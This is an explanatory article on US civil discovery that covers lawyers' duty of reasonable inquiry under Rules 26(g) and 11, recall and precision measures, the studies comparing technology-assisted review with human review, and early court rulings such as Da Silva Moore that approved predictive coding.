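# How courts have tested machine-assisted document review and punished fabricated citations

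## Document discovery, citations and the lawyer's duty of reasonable inquiry

Lawyers in civil cases use software for some of their document review, legal research and drafting. In document review, a company that must give its opponent copies of relevant emails runs a program that picks out the likely messages, and people read only some of them. American courts have accepted this practice since 2012. For research and drafting, lawyers can use a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write a legal argument complete with references to earlier decisions. Since 2023, courts have penalized lawyers who filed such arguments when some of the cited decisions did not exist. In both uses, a lawyer who signs a paper in a lawsuit vouches for it and must first make a reasonable inquiry, a duty decades older than the software.

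Most of the cases come from the United States district courts, the federal trial courts. The rules of procedure there date from 1938. U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* quotes Rule 1, which gives their purpose as the "just, speedy, and inexpensive determination" of every case. State courts have their own rules, many of them close to the federal ones.

### Discovery and document review

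Discovery is the pretrial stage of a lawsuit in which each side can require the other to hand over information. Under Rule 26(b)(1), a party may obtain anything relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case, unless it is privileged, such as confidential legal advice. That includes documents that hurt the side holding them. The committee that drafts the rules explained this wide scope in its 1983 notes, reproduced by Justia. Quoting a 1947 Supreme Court decision, it wrote that proper litigation depends on "mutual knowledge of all the relevant facts".

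A party requests documents by serving a request for production under Rule 34. A buyer who claims that a pump maker hid a defect might ask for all communications about failures of a certain seal over three years. The request must describe each category "with reasonable particularity", according to the text in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*. The pump maker, now the producing party, has 30 days to answer in writing. If it objects to part of the request, it must state whether it is withholding anything because of that objection.

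The producing party's lawyers then work out which employees are likely to have relevant material, copy their mailboxes and shared folders, and remove duplicates and useless file types. The remaining documents are called the collection. A person or a program decides whether each document in the collection is responsive, meaning that it falls within the request, and lawyers hold back the privileged ones. Grossman and Cormack (2018), in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, call this step "review for production".

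Rule 34 covers data in any medium, so the collections are large. Schieneman and Gricks (2013), in *The Implications of Rule 26(g) on the Use of Technology-Assisted Review*, put the typical range at tens of thousands to millions of documents. An employee who sends and receives 50 emails each working day accumulates about 12,500 a year, so a company with only a hundred such employees would accumulate 3.75 million in three years. The fastest review speed that Schieneman and Gricks cite is about 100 documents an hour, so one person would need 37,500 hours, or nearly nineteen years of full-time work, to review them all.

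Most of the documents that lawyers would have to read in discovery are irrelevant. In one case that Schieneman and Gricks describe, 206 mailboxes held 400,000 documents. Only 2.7% contained any of the chosen keywords, and 0.2%, about 800 documents, were relevant in any way. Such low rates explain the appeal of technology-assisted review (TAR). The Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer, Second Edition* (2023) defines TAR as a process in which a computer system takes experts' judgments on a smaller set of documents and extrapolates them to the rest.

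With or without software, the producing party searches its own files for evidence against itself, and the requesting party sees only what that party hands over. If a damaging email is left out, the requesting party may never learn that it exists. The two sides can negotiate the search method in advance, in an ESI ("electronically stored information") protocol, but the requesting party still takes the result largely on trust.

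### What a citation does

In a common-law system such as the American one, judicial decisions are a source of law. A trial court must follow earlier rulings on the same point by the courts above it, and it often gives weight to rulings by courts that cannot bind it. Lawyers therefore cite decisions that support the legal claims in their briefs, which are written arguments to the judge.

Lawyers cite the U.S. Supreme Court's *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991), a decision about signatures on court papers, as 498 U.S. 533 because it starts at page 533 of volume 498 of the United States Reports. Anyone with access to a law library can use that citation to check that the decision exists and that it supports the sentence citing it. A citation is fabricated if the decision does not exist, while a misdescribed authority is a real decision that does not support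 the sentence.

Judges have too many cases to research each one from scratch, so they start from the authorities cited in the two sides' briefs. Each side also relies on the other's citations, because it has to answer them, usually within weeks, by showing that each case is different, outdated or wrong. An invented case wastes more of the opponent's time than a weak one. The opponent can read a weak case and reply to it, but to establish that a case does not exist, it must rule out typing errors, obscure reporters and unpublished decisions. If the judge repeats the invention in an opinion, later lawyers may cite that opinion in good faith.

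### What the signature certifies

Two rules attach a duty to the lawyer's signature, and Rule 11(d) keeps them apart by excluding discovery papers from Rule 11.

In discovery, Rule 26(g) requires at least one lawyer, or the party personally if it has no lawyer, to sign every response to a request for production. The signer certifies, to the best of their knowledge and belief "formed after a reasonable inquiry", that the response is consistent with the rules and warranted by law, that it has no improper purpose such as delay, and that it is "neither unreasonable nor unduly burdensome or expensive". The last condition depends on the needs of the case, the discovery so far, the amount in controversy and the importance of the issues.

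Nothing in that list requires a complete production. Rule 26(g) does use the words "complete and correct", but it applies them to disclosures, meaning information such as witnesses and damages figures that each side must provide without a request. Courts have sometimes missed this distinction. EDRM's *Fed.R.Civ.P. 26(g) Was Violated by Permitting Client Searches With Minimal Oversight* describes a ruling in which a judge applied "complete and correct" to a discovery response. Schieneman and Gricks call the narrower reading the more widely accepted one, and the rule's text supports it. The lawyers in that ruling would probably have lost anyway, because letting clients do the searching with little supervision is hard to call a reasonable inquiry.

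The drafting committee explained what counts as a reasonable inquiry in 1983, when it added Rule 26(g). By signing, the lawyer certifies "a reasonable effort to assure that the client has provided" all the responsive documents it has, but does not guarantee that the client's factual answers are true. The standard is objective, so good intentions are not enough, and the judge considers all the circumstances. A lawyer may rely on what the client and other lawyers in the case report if doing so is appropriate.

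The underlying principle is proportionality, which requires the burden of discovery to fit the case. Rule 26(b)(1) applies it to what a party can request, directing the court to consider the importance of the issues, the amount in controversy, each side's resources and access to the information, the importance of the discovery to the outcome, and whether its burden outweighs its likely benefit. Proportionality also applies to the certification. A $500,000 search would be hard to justify in a dispute over $200,000, even if it would find more documents than a cheaper one.

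Rule 11(b) governs pleadings, motions, briefs and other papers that go to the court. The signer also certifies these papers after an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances". Factual claims must have evidence or be likely to have it, and the paper must not serve an improper purpose. The clause that matters for citations is Rule 11(b)(2), which requires each legal contention, including claims and defenses, to be "warranted by existing law" or to rest on a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law.

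Rule 11(b) covers each legal contention but does not mention citations. A citation is the lawyer's evidence that existing law supports the contention. A brief that cites an invented case might still state the law correctly, because some real case may hold the same thing. But the lawyer would struggle to show that they made any real inquiry into the law before signing.

When the Supreme Court decided *Business Guides*, Rule 11 expressly provided that a signature certified that the signer had read the paper. The committee dropped those words in 1993 as unnecessary, explaining in its note, printed in Justia's *Rule 11. Signing Pleadings, Motions, and Other Papers*, that the other duties "obviously require" reading before filing. Neither version expressly requires the signer to read the cases that the paper cites. That duty has to come from the word "reasonable", on which the committee's 1983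 note gives some guidance. A judge should avoid hindsight and consider how much time the signer had, whether the signer's view of the law was plausible, and whether the signer depended on another lawyer. CustomsMobile's *Rule 11. Signing Pleadings, Motions, and Other Papers*, a copy checked in January 2026, lists no amendment after 2007, so the rule's wording dates from well before language models.

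Rules 26(g) and 11 both require reasonable inquiry, but under Rule 26(g) a lawyer can properly sign for a production while knowing that some responsive documents are probably missing. Schieneman and Gricks regard this as central to the rule and say lawyers largely ignored it until TAR made the shortfall calculable. Rule 11 has no similar allowance. How much inquiry is reasonable depends on the circumstances, but a brief does not comply just because most of its legal contentions are warranted.

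The two rules also carry different penalties. Under Rule 26(g) a judge must impose a sanction for an improper certification unless the signer had substantial justification. Under Rule 11 the judge may impose one, but only as severe as needed to deter repetition. An opponent who wants Rule 11 sanctions must first give the signer 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper, though a judge can also start the process without a motion. Yet Richard Marcus, a law professor quoted by Schieneman and Gricks, observed in 2008 that Rule 26(g), the mandatory rule, had "slipped from view" after 1983, while Rule 11 became the most prominent rule of its day.

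### Who decides

A district judge, whom the president appoints for life with the Senate's consent, oversees each federal case. District judges commonly refer discovery disputes to a magistrate judge, whom the district's judges appoint for a renewable eight-year term. A party has 14 days to object to a magistrate judge's discovery order, and the district judge will change the order only if it is clearly erroneous or contrary to law. In a large or technical case, the court may also appoint a special master, often a retired judge or a specialist lawyer, to supervise discovery. The parties usually pay the master's fees.

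Discovery orders seldom reach an appeals court, because a party normally cannot appeal until the final judgment. Most of the law on document review therefore consists of rulings by individual trial-level judges, which other judges may find persuasive but need not follow.

### Recall, precision, prevalence and elusion

Knowing how much a search found helps in judging whether it was reasonable. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 documents, 100 of them responsive, and a review marks 120 as responsive.

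| | Responsive in fact | Not responsive in fact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Left out (the null set) | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four measures come from this table:

- Prevalence, also called richness, is the responsive share of the whole collection: 100 / 1,000 = 10%.
- Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the review found: 80 / 100 = 80%.
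- Precision is the share of the marked documents that really are responsive: 80 / 120 = 67%.
- The elusion rate is the share of the null set that is in fact responsive: 20 / 880 = 2.3%.

Recall matters most to the requesting party, but it is easy to achieve by sacrificing precision. A party that handed over all 1,000 documents would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%, and its opponent would have to search them for the 100 relevant ones.

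A review can have a low elusion rate and still miss a large share of the responsive documents, especially when prevalence is low. This review had an elusion rate of 2.3% but missed a fifth of them. If only 10 of the 1,000 documents were responsive, a review that found none of them would have an elusion rate of just 1% and a recall of zero. Prevalence is usually between 5% and 10%, according to Schieneman and Gricks, but it can be a tenth of that. To calculate recall, one first multiplies the elusion rate by the size of the null set to get the number of missed documents (2.3% of 880 is about 20). Recall is the number of documents found divided by the total found and missed: 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%.

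In a real case nobody knows which documents are responsive across the whole collection, so lawyers draw a random sample, have a person judge each document in it, and use the results to estimate the rest. Schieneman and Gricks give the example of a collection of one million documents. A sample of 2,395 is enough to estimate prevalence, the share of documents that are responsive, to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. This means that about 95 of every 100 such samples would give a range containing the true figure. If 1% of the sample is responsive, the range is 0.6% to 1.4%, or 6,000 to 14,000 documents. Any recall figure based on this estimate is also uncertain.

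Sampling of this kind is validation, which estimates the quality of a whole process by examining part of its output. Verification is checking one item against its source, as when a lawyer looks up a cited case and reads it. A review can pass validation with thousands of individual errors in it, because the sample only estimates how common they are. Verification shows only whether the item checked is correct. The judge and the opponent can look up a published case themselves, but only the producing party has access to the null set.

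Lawyers have always signed for some work they did not personally read or repeat. The committee's notes allow them to rely, within reason, on clients and other lawyers, and then some person has usually done the reading, which may not be true when they rely on a machine. *Technology-Assisted Review for Discovery Requests* (Lau and Lee, 2017), a guide for federal judges, outlines factors for deciding whether and how the use of TAR may qualify as a reasonable inquiry under Rule 26(g). A brief drafted by a language model raises a similar problem under Rule 11. The question in both cases is when a lawyer may rely on machine output that no person has fully read, and what check makes that reliance reasonable.

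## 1985 to 2011: tests of how much human review finds

Before 2012, many litigators believed that lawyers who read every document, or searched with well-chosen keywords, would find nearly everything relevant. In 2007 The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, called it a "myth" that human review of large collections is "as accurate and complete as possible". Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, quote that passage and list the assumptions behind the belief: that a request for production defines its target more precisely than an ordinary search does, that lawyers judge relevance better than other people, and that reading every document is the easiest method to defend in court. The last assumption is a legal opinion, but researchers can measure how much lawyers find, and began doing so in the 1980s.

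### Keyword search in a train accident case

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied keyword search in a real lawsuit over a San Francisco Bay Area train that failed to stop at the end of the line. The defense used STAIRS, an IBM program that finds every document containing a chosen combination of words, to search just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages). The two principal defense lawyers decided they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents to defend the case. They wrote 51 requests for information, which two paralegals turned into searches. The lawyers read the results and asked for more until they stated in writing that they were satisfied, meaning they believed they had more than 75%.

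Blair and Maron measured the results for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. Precision averaged 79%. Recall averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%.

To calculate recall, Blair and Maron had to estimate how many relevant documents the searches had missed. For most requests, less than 2% of the collection was relevant, so a random sample of all the leftover documents would have needed to be enormous. They instead drew random samples from parts of the leftovers that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers judged the samples without knowing that these were not ordinary search results. The estimate excluded any relevant documents the searches had missed outside those parts, so the 20% recall figure is an upper estimate. Blair and Maron thought they might have found fewer than half of the relevant documents that the searches missed.

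Keyword searches missed documents because people described the same thing in different words. Critics called the accident an "accident", while those who might bear some blame called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". A search for "trap correction" missed documents that called the same system the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" or the "air truck". Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours tracing the names for that one system and stopped only because they ran out of time.

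Adding words to narrow a search makes it more likely to miss relevant documents. A search on two words finds a relevant document only if the searcher thinks of both words and the document contains both. In Blair and Maron's illustration, the probabilities that the searcher thinks of each word are 0.6 and 0.5, and the probabilities that a relevant document contains each word are 0.7 and 0.6. If these events are independent, the chance of finding the document is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.126, or about one in eight. With five words and every probability at 0.7, the chance is 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3%.

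The lawyers could not easily notice this, because four out of five documents they saw were relevant and they never saw the ones the searches left out.

Gerard Salton, a leading researcher on text search, objected that broader searches would have raised recall at the expense of precision. His objection had some merit, since Blair and Maron rejected one set of broader searches because it would have returned 420 documents, which a reviewer working at 100 an hour could read in about four hours. But some single words returned more than 10,000. Blair (1996), in *STAIRS redux*, later defended the study's method of estimating recall. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, write that nobody has contradicted the result in 35 years. They cite later tests in which keyword searches averaged 22% and 24% recall, though in another the average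 was 57%.

These figures measure how well the lawyers' searches found relevant documents, not how well the lawyers judged the documents they read. When Blair and Maron gave the lawyers some of the same documents again, their second judgments were almost perfectly consistent with their first. The study left open how well a large team would do if it read every document.

### How often reviewers agree

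*Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) tested human review using documents that the US Department of Justice had demanded about Verizon's purchase of MCI, another telephone company. For four months, 225 lawyers reviewed 1.6 million documents, seven days a week and sixteen hours a day. The review cost $13.6 million, or about $8.50 a document.

About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers each read the same random sample of 5,000 of these documents without knowing the original decisions. Two companies ran their classification software over nearly the whole collection. Roitblat and colleagues compared all four results with the original review.

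| | Agreement with original review | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A (people) | 75.6% | 48.8% | 19.7% |
| Team B (people) | 72.0% | 53.9% | 18.3% |
| System C (software) | 83.2% | 45.8% | 27.1% |
| System D (software) | 83.6% | 52.7% | 29.5% |

Teams A and B agreed with each other on 70% of the documents, but most of that agreement was on irrelevant documents. The original lawyers had marked only 488 of the 5,000 documents as responsive, so a team that marked none would have agreed with them 90% of the time.

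A stricter measure is overlap, the number of documents that both reviews marked responsive divided by the number that at least one of them marked. From the same data, Grossman and Cormack calculated an overlap of 28% between Teams A and B, and 16% between either team and the original review. They contrast these figures with the overlaps of 42% to 49% that Ellen Voorhees found among professional searchers judging topics unrelated to litigation. The documents were different, but the figures don't support the idea that lawyers with a request for production judge more consistently than other people.

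Recall and precision require an answer key, a set of judgments that the researchers treat as correct. The table uses the original review by 225 lawyers, who were probably tired, and Roitblat and colleagues doubted that anyone knew which documents were truly relevant. Patrick Oot, a senior Verizon litigator and one of the paper's three authors, also ruled on the 1,487 documents on which Teams A and B disagreed. Using his rulings and the two teams' shared judgments as the key, Grossman and Cormack calculated that the same review by Team A had a recall of 77% instead of 49% and a precision of 61% instead of 20%. One of the software companies had already used Oot's rulings to prepare its system, so the researchers could not fairly use them to score the software.

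Barnett and Godjevac (2011) compared seven groups of reviewers and also found low agreement, with no group clearly better than the rest. They observed that people in the field still typically treated human review as the gold standard for judging computers.

Researchers disagreed about the cause. According to e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012), Grossman and Cormack blamed human error, while the information scientists Webber, Chandar and Carterette argued that relevance is inherently fuzzy. Better supervision should raise recall if the cause is carelessness. But if relevance is fuzzy, even an excellent review will score well below 100%, because another competent person would have marked different documents as relevant in the answer key.

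### The TREC Legal Track

From 2006 to 2011 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, ran a public test of search methods for litigation as part of its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). Oard, Baron and colleagues (2010) explain in *Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* that the usual ways of evaluating search could barely handle the scale of discovery.

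The organizers took a real collection and wrote an imaginary complaint and requests for production for it. They first used nearly seven million documents from the tobacco industry, and in 2009 they switched to emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Teams in the 2008 and 2009 interactive tasks could use any mix of software and human effort to search the collection, and they submitted the documents they considered responsive. For each request, a senior lawyer called the Topic Authority played the part of the lead lawyer and explained what counted as responsive. Nobody could read the whole collection to make an answer key, so volunteers judged a sample and the organizers extrapolated the results to the rest.

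The volunteers' judgments were inconsistent. Roitblat and colleagues report that when volunteers in 2008 reviewed documents from earlier years, they accepted only 58% of those that earlier volunteers had called relevant. The organizers therefore let the teams appeal to the Topic Authority, who upheld about 80% of the 2008 appeals. On one request, the appeals raised the leading team's measured recall by 47%, to 62.4%, although the documents it had submitted stayed the same.

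### Grossman and Cormack's comparison

Maura Grossman, a litigator, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, used the 2009 results to compare TAR with human review. Eleven teams had worked on seven requests, searching a collection of 836,165 Enron emails and attachments. Grossman and Cormack chose two of the teams. H5, a San Francisco company, wrote many narrow search rules and completed one request. Cormack's own Waterloo team completed four, using software that kept learning from its reviewers' decisions.

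The results for human review came from the volunteers' judgments on samples of about 7,000 documents per request. Law students had judged two of the five requests, and lawyers working for document-review companies had judged the other three. The answer key used the same judgments, except where a team had appealed and the Topic Authority had made the final decision.

| Subject of request | Human reviewers | Recall, TAR | Recall, human | Precision, TAR | Precision, human |
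|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | Law students | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | Law students | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | Professionals | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Keeping or destroying documents | Professionals | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Football and gambling on it | Professionals | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
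| Average | | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The difference in average precision was statistically significant (P < 0.001), meaning that chance alone would very rarely produce one so large. The difference in average recall was not significant, and it came from two requests on which the professional reviewers did badly. On the other three, the two methods were roughly level. The TAR teams read an average of 1.9% of the collection to get these results.

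Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 responsive documents that the professional reviewers had missed on two of the requests. They classed 65% as plain errors, 31% as misreadings of the instructions and only 4% as debatable. One reviewer had rejected an email whose writer expected to be "shredding" until 11 a.m., although the request covered document destruction. The percentages support their view that error causes most disagreement. But they classified the documents themselves, and included only documents that the Topic Authority had already ruled responsive.

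### Are machines at least as good as people?

Grossman and Cormack concluded that TAR "can (and does) yield more accurate results than exhaustive manual review". Some advocates of TAR took this to mean that machines generally do better than people. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues argue in *Humans Against the Machines* (2020) that neither this study nor the Verizon study supports that claim. They are lawyers and consultants who use TAR in almost all their own cases but want people to check what it selects.

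One of their objections is that people did much of the work on the TAR side. A person had read every document the Waterloo team submitted, so the team's high precision came partly from human judgment. Grossman and Cormack had acknowledged in 2011 that both processes combined human judgment with software, so their data cannot show how the software performs alone.

The choice of teams is a more serious problem. Grossman and Cormack picked H5 and Waterloo as the teams most likely to beat human review, already knowing that they had scored best on their requests. They adjusted the significance test to account for choosing from eleven teams. That reduces the risk of mistaking luck for skill, but the two teams were still not typical. Keeling and colleagues report average recall of 41% across all 24 entries from 2009, against 59% for the human reviewers. Their average includes two requests that the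 human figure leaves out, and the organizers considered the results for one of those unreliable. On the five shared requests, the 17 entries still average only 49%. Grossman and Cormack conceded in 2020 that most of the TAR methods at TREC did worse than manual review.

Keeling and colleagues also say that the human reviewers were too weak a comparison, since many were unpaid law students and nobody gave their work the second check that is usual in a real case. The complaint about the missing check is fair. William Webber, an information scientist whom they cite, found that human results improved on all but one request when he reassigned the most erratic reviewers' work to more reliable ones. The complaint about students is weaker, because the students averaged 78% recall on their two requests, while the professionals averaged 47% on their three. Keeling and colleagues cite the 65% rate of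 plain errors as evidence against the students, but professionals had reviewed both requests in that analysis. eDiscovery Daily reported a later study by Webber in which two high-school students with no legal training did better than trained reviewers.

The answer key may have favored the TAR teams. Only they could appeal, and the Topic Authority knew that every appeal came from a team. On average the teams won 90% of their appeals. One of the two chosen teams appealed more than half of its disagreements with the reviewers, and the other appealed 97.5%, compared with an average of 32% across all eleven teams. Sampling magnified the effect because the organizers had sampled lightly from the documents that no team had marked. Each sampled document stood for many others, so a successful appeal over one could count up to 150 times as much as an appeal over another document. Webber calculated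 that on one request, the law students' precision rises from 5% to 41% if the sample results are not projected to the whole collection.

Grossman and Cormack point to biases in the other direction. If a reviewer made a mistake and no team appealed, the mistake stayed in the key as the correct answer. The reviewers had more detailed instructions than the teams. Their samples also contained a higher share of relevant documents than the full collection, where boredom might have led them to miss more. Nobody has measured how far the opposing biases cancel out. The human precision figures look the least reliable because they depend heavily on the lightly sampled documents.

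Keeling and colleagues ran a test on a case with more than 10 million documents. They set a TAR model to reach 75% recall, at which its precision was 81%, and had people review the documents it selected. They report that this review raised precision to 96.4%, but that figure seems to be a mistake. In a sample of 1,602 selected documents, the reviewers rejected 218, and experts found that 57 of those were responsive. The 96.4% is 1 − 57/1,602, which treats all 1,384 documents that the reviewers kept as correct. If the model's precision really was 81%, about 1,293 of the sampled documents were responsive and the reviewers kept about 1,236 of them. That would put precision after review at 1,236/1,384, or about 89%. Human review still improved precision, but it lowered recall by about three percentage points. The reviewers saw only what the model had selected, so the test cannot show whether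 they would have found more by reading everything.

The dispute remains unresolved. Keeling and colleagues acknowledge that a later study by Grossman and Cormack reached similar results, but they set it aside because, in their experience, advocates of TAR rarely cite it. Grossman and Cormack (2021) complained of people who use "pseudo-science and various logical fallacies" to attack research that contradicts their claims. The 2009 data support the narrow conclusion that, on five requests about one company's email, two skilled teams matched or beat the recall of ordinary reviewers while reading about a fiftieth of the documents. The official report on the 2011 track, quoted by eDiscovery Daily, reached a similar conclusion about "several participants" from 2008 to 2011, describing their recall as about as high as the available methods could measure.

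### Why the human baseline mattered in court

Rule 26(g) requires only a reasonable inquiry, so a court did not need proof that machines are better than people. Roitblat and colleagues designed their study around that standard. They assumed that the usual review by trained readers is reasonable, and argued that software that does equally well should count as reasonable too. An opponent could reply that if human review finds only half of the responsive documents, it is inadequate too. That argument would cast doubt on most of the productions that lawyers had certified for decades, probably including the opponent's own.

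Lawyers who didn't use technology-assisted review (TAR) rarely read every document. They usually ran a keyword search and read only the results, so they missed responsive documents at both steps. In an example from Grossman and Cormack, keywords catch 70% of the responsive documents and reviewers recognize 70% of those, so the process finds 49% overall. Keeling and colleagues agree that nobody really reads everything, and they knew of no study that compared TAR with keyword search followed by review.

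When a federal magistrate judge approved TAR in *Da Silva Moore* in 2012, he cited the 2011 comparison. Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations* reproduces a passage in which he wrote that the chosen method should have higher recall and higher precision than an alternative, at a cost proportionate to the value of the case. Under that test, if a requesting party objects that TAR will miss a quarter of the documents, it must also propose another method that would miss fewer at a proportionate cost.

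## 2012 to 2016: courts accept technology-assisted review

Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, wrote the first published opinion approving technology-assisted review (TAR), *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe & MSL Group* (2012). Three years later, he described the right to use TAR as settled law. Judges and lawyers at first called TAR predictive coding or computer-assisted review, and many early disputes were about how the producing party trained its software.

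### How lawyers train the software

The early cases involved TAR 1.0, in which lawyers first train a program and then apply it to the whole collection. The mining companies Rio Tinto and Vale described their versions in a letter that Peck attached to his opinion in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale S.A.* (2015). The usual steps are:

1. Lawyers draw a random sample of the collection, called the control set, and mark each document as responsive or not. The sample shows roughly how many responsive documents to expect, and later serves as a test of the program.
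2. They mark another group of documents, the seed set, to start the training. They may choose these at random, with keywords or by judgment.
3. The program finds features that distinguish the responsive documents from the others and uses them to score the whole collection. Lawyers mark another batch and the program recalculates the scores. They repeat this until the predictions are accurate enough or stop changing much.
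4. The program ranks the documents by score, and the lawyers choose a cut-off. In an example that Peck gave in a 2011 article, documents scoring above 50 out of 100 make up only 20% of the collection but include 97% of the relevant ones. A lower cut-off finds more responsive documents but also lets in more irrelevant ones.
5. Lawyers read a random sample of the documents below the cut-off to estimate how many responsive ones the program missed.

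Parties argued over the seed set because one error in it can affect how the program scores many other documents. If a lawyer marks a damaging email as irrelevant, the program may give every similar email a low score, and nobody will read them. Requesting parties therefore asked to see the seed set, including the irrelevant documents, which they would not normally receive in discovery.

TAR 2.0, or continuous active learning, has no separate training stage. Reviewers start with a few examples and then read the documents that the program ranks highest. The program uses their decisions to update the ranking and supply the next batch, and they stop when they find few new responsive documents. Every decision trains the program, so the seed set soon becomes a small part of the training. The two sides also no longer have to argue about whether the software is stable enough to apply to the rest of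 the collection. A requesting party still has to trust the reviewers' decisions and their choice of when to stop.

Gordon Cormack and Maura Grossman compared the two approaches in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2014). On eight review tasks, continuous active learning generally required less human reading than the TAR 1.0 methods to reach a given recall. The pair had a stake in the result because "continuous active learning" is their trademark, according to The Sedona Conference. Peck cited the study in *Rio Tinto* when he wrote that the contents of the seed set matter much less under this method.

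### Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe

Five women sued the advertising group Publicis and its American public relations subsidiary, MSL, alleging that the companies paid women less and kept them out of senior jobs. MSL agreed to search the email of certain employees, which came to about three million messages.

Peck did not order anyone to use predictive coding, and he corrected early blog reports that said he had. Both sides accepted it in principle, and the plaintiffs' consultants called themselves "big proponents" of it. Peck had recommended it in his 2011 article, and he told MSL's lawyer at a conference, "You must have thought you died and went to Heaven" when the case came to him.

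MSL wanted to train the software and then review and produce only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at $5 each, or $200,000 in total. Peck called this a "pig in a poke", because nobody could tell whether 40,000 was enough without knowing how many relevant documents ranked lower.

The protocol he signed in February 2012 began with a random sample of 2,399 emails. For a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence, the standard formula gives 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02² = 2,401, which a small correction for the size of the collection reduces to 2,399. A collection a third of the size would still have needed 2,395. Senior lawyers for MSL marked the sample and added documents from keyword searches to complete the seed set, including 4,000 found with the plaintiffs' own keywords.

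The protocol then called for seven training rounds of at least 500 documents each. MSL could stop early if a round changed the predicted number of relevant documents by less than 5% and produced no new "hot", or highly relevant, ones. Its lawyers would then check a random sample of 2,399 documents the program had rejected. Before producing documents the program had selected, they would read every one, although MSL could ask for relief if there were more than 40,000. MSL agreed to show the plaintiffs all the non-privileged documents it marked during the process, whether or not they were relevant. Peck warned that if the results still looked unstable after seven rounds, he might order another "five or 500 or whatever it takes".

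The plaintiffs nevertheless objected to the entire protocol, complaining that the court had largely rejected their version. They argued that Rule 26(g) required MSL's lawyers to certify that the production was "complete" and "correct", and that approving the protocol gave those lawyers "unlawful 'cover'". Peck replied that they had misread the rule, which applies those words to disclosures, not to responses like MSL's. He added that no lawyer could honestly certify a complete production from more than three million emails, whatever the search method.

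The plaintiffs also relied on Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, which require judges to keep unreliable expert testimony from the jury. *Plaintiff Objections* (2012) argued that formal evidence would have exposed the method as unreliable, and pointed to the government's TREC tests as a source of reliability standards. Peck held that Rule 702 and *Daubert* govern evidence at trial, not searches in discovery. Whether a jury may see an email depends on the email itself, not on how the lawyers found it. This reading is sound, but it meant that MSL did not have to prove its software's accuracy under oath. Both sides' consultants had spoken unsworn at the hearings, though Peck noted that the plaintiffs had never asked him to swear them in.

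The plaintiffs' best argument was that the protocol did not say how many relevant documents in the final sample of rejected emails would count as a failure. They accused the court of "kicking the can down the road". Peck answered that the decision should wait until the parties knew what the sample contained and how much the review would cost. One "hot" document might justify retraining the program, while several that added nothing new might not matter.

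That approach suits a proportionality test, but it gave the plaintiffs no set threshold that the review had to meet. The sample also could not rule out a substantial number of missed documents. Even if MSL's lawyers found no relevant documents in it, the plaintiffs could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 0.125%, which would still allow about 3,600 relevant emails among the 2.9 million rejected.

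Peck gave five reasons for approving the use of predictive coding in this case:

- The parties had agreed to use it.
- There were more than three million documents to review.
- It was superior to the available alternatives, reading every document or searching with keywords.
- Discovery had to be cost-effective and proportionate.
- MSL had proposed a transparent process.

His evidence of superiority was the two studies by Roitblat and colleagues and by Grossman and Cormack, which support a narrower claim than his. But he did not need the software to be very accurate because the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, he wrote, "do not require perfection". District Judge Andrew Carter upheld the ruling in April 2012, according to Norton Rose Fulbright Canada's *US Judge Allows Use Of Computer Software For Assessing Relevancy* (2012).

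### Acceptance over objection

In the same week as Carter's ruling, a Virginia state judge, James Chamblin, approved predictive coding over the requesting side's objection in *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*, a dispute over collapsed aircraft hangars. He left the requesting side free to complain later if the production seemed incomplete. The results were apparently good. *Understanding Dynamo Holdings Predictive Coding* (2016), a blog post on a later case, cites *Global Aerospace* as an example of recall and precision between 80% and 95%.

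In *Progressive Casualty Insurance v. Delaney* (2014), Magistrate Judge Peggy Leen refused to let an insurer switch to predictive coding. The parties had agreed to search with keywords and have lawyers review the results, about 565,000 documents. The insurer found the manual review too slow and switched without consent from its opponent or the court. Leen ordered it to produce the documents that the keywords had found, apart from privileged ones.

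Leen's opinion described predictive coding as an accurate way to answer a discovery request, and cited studies that found it more accurate than human review or keyword searches. Judge Ronald Buch of the US Tax Court, who cited her opinion two months later, attributed her refusal to a lack of transparency and cooperation. A ruling from the same month as Leen's supports his reading. In *Bridgestone Americas v. IBM*, a magistrate judge in Tennessee let a party change methods partway through its review. That party had offered to share its seed set, and the judge said he expected "full openness".

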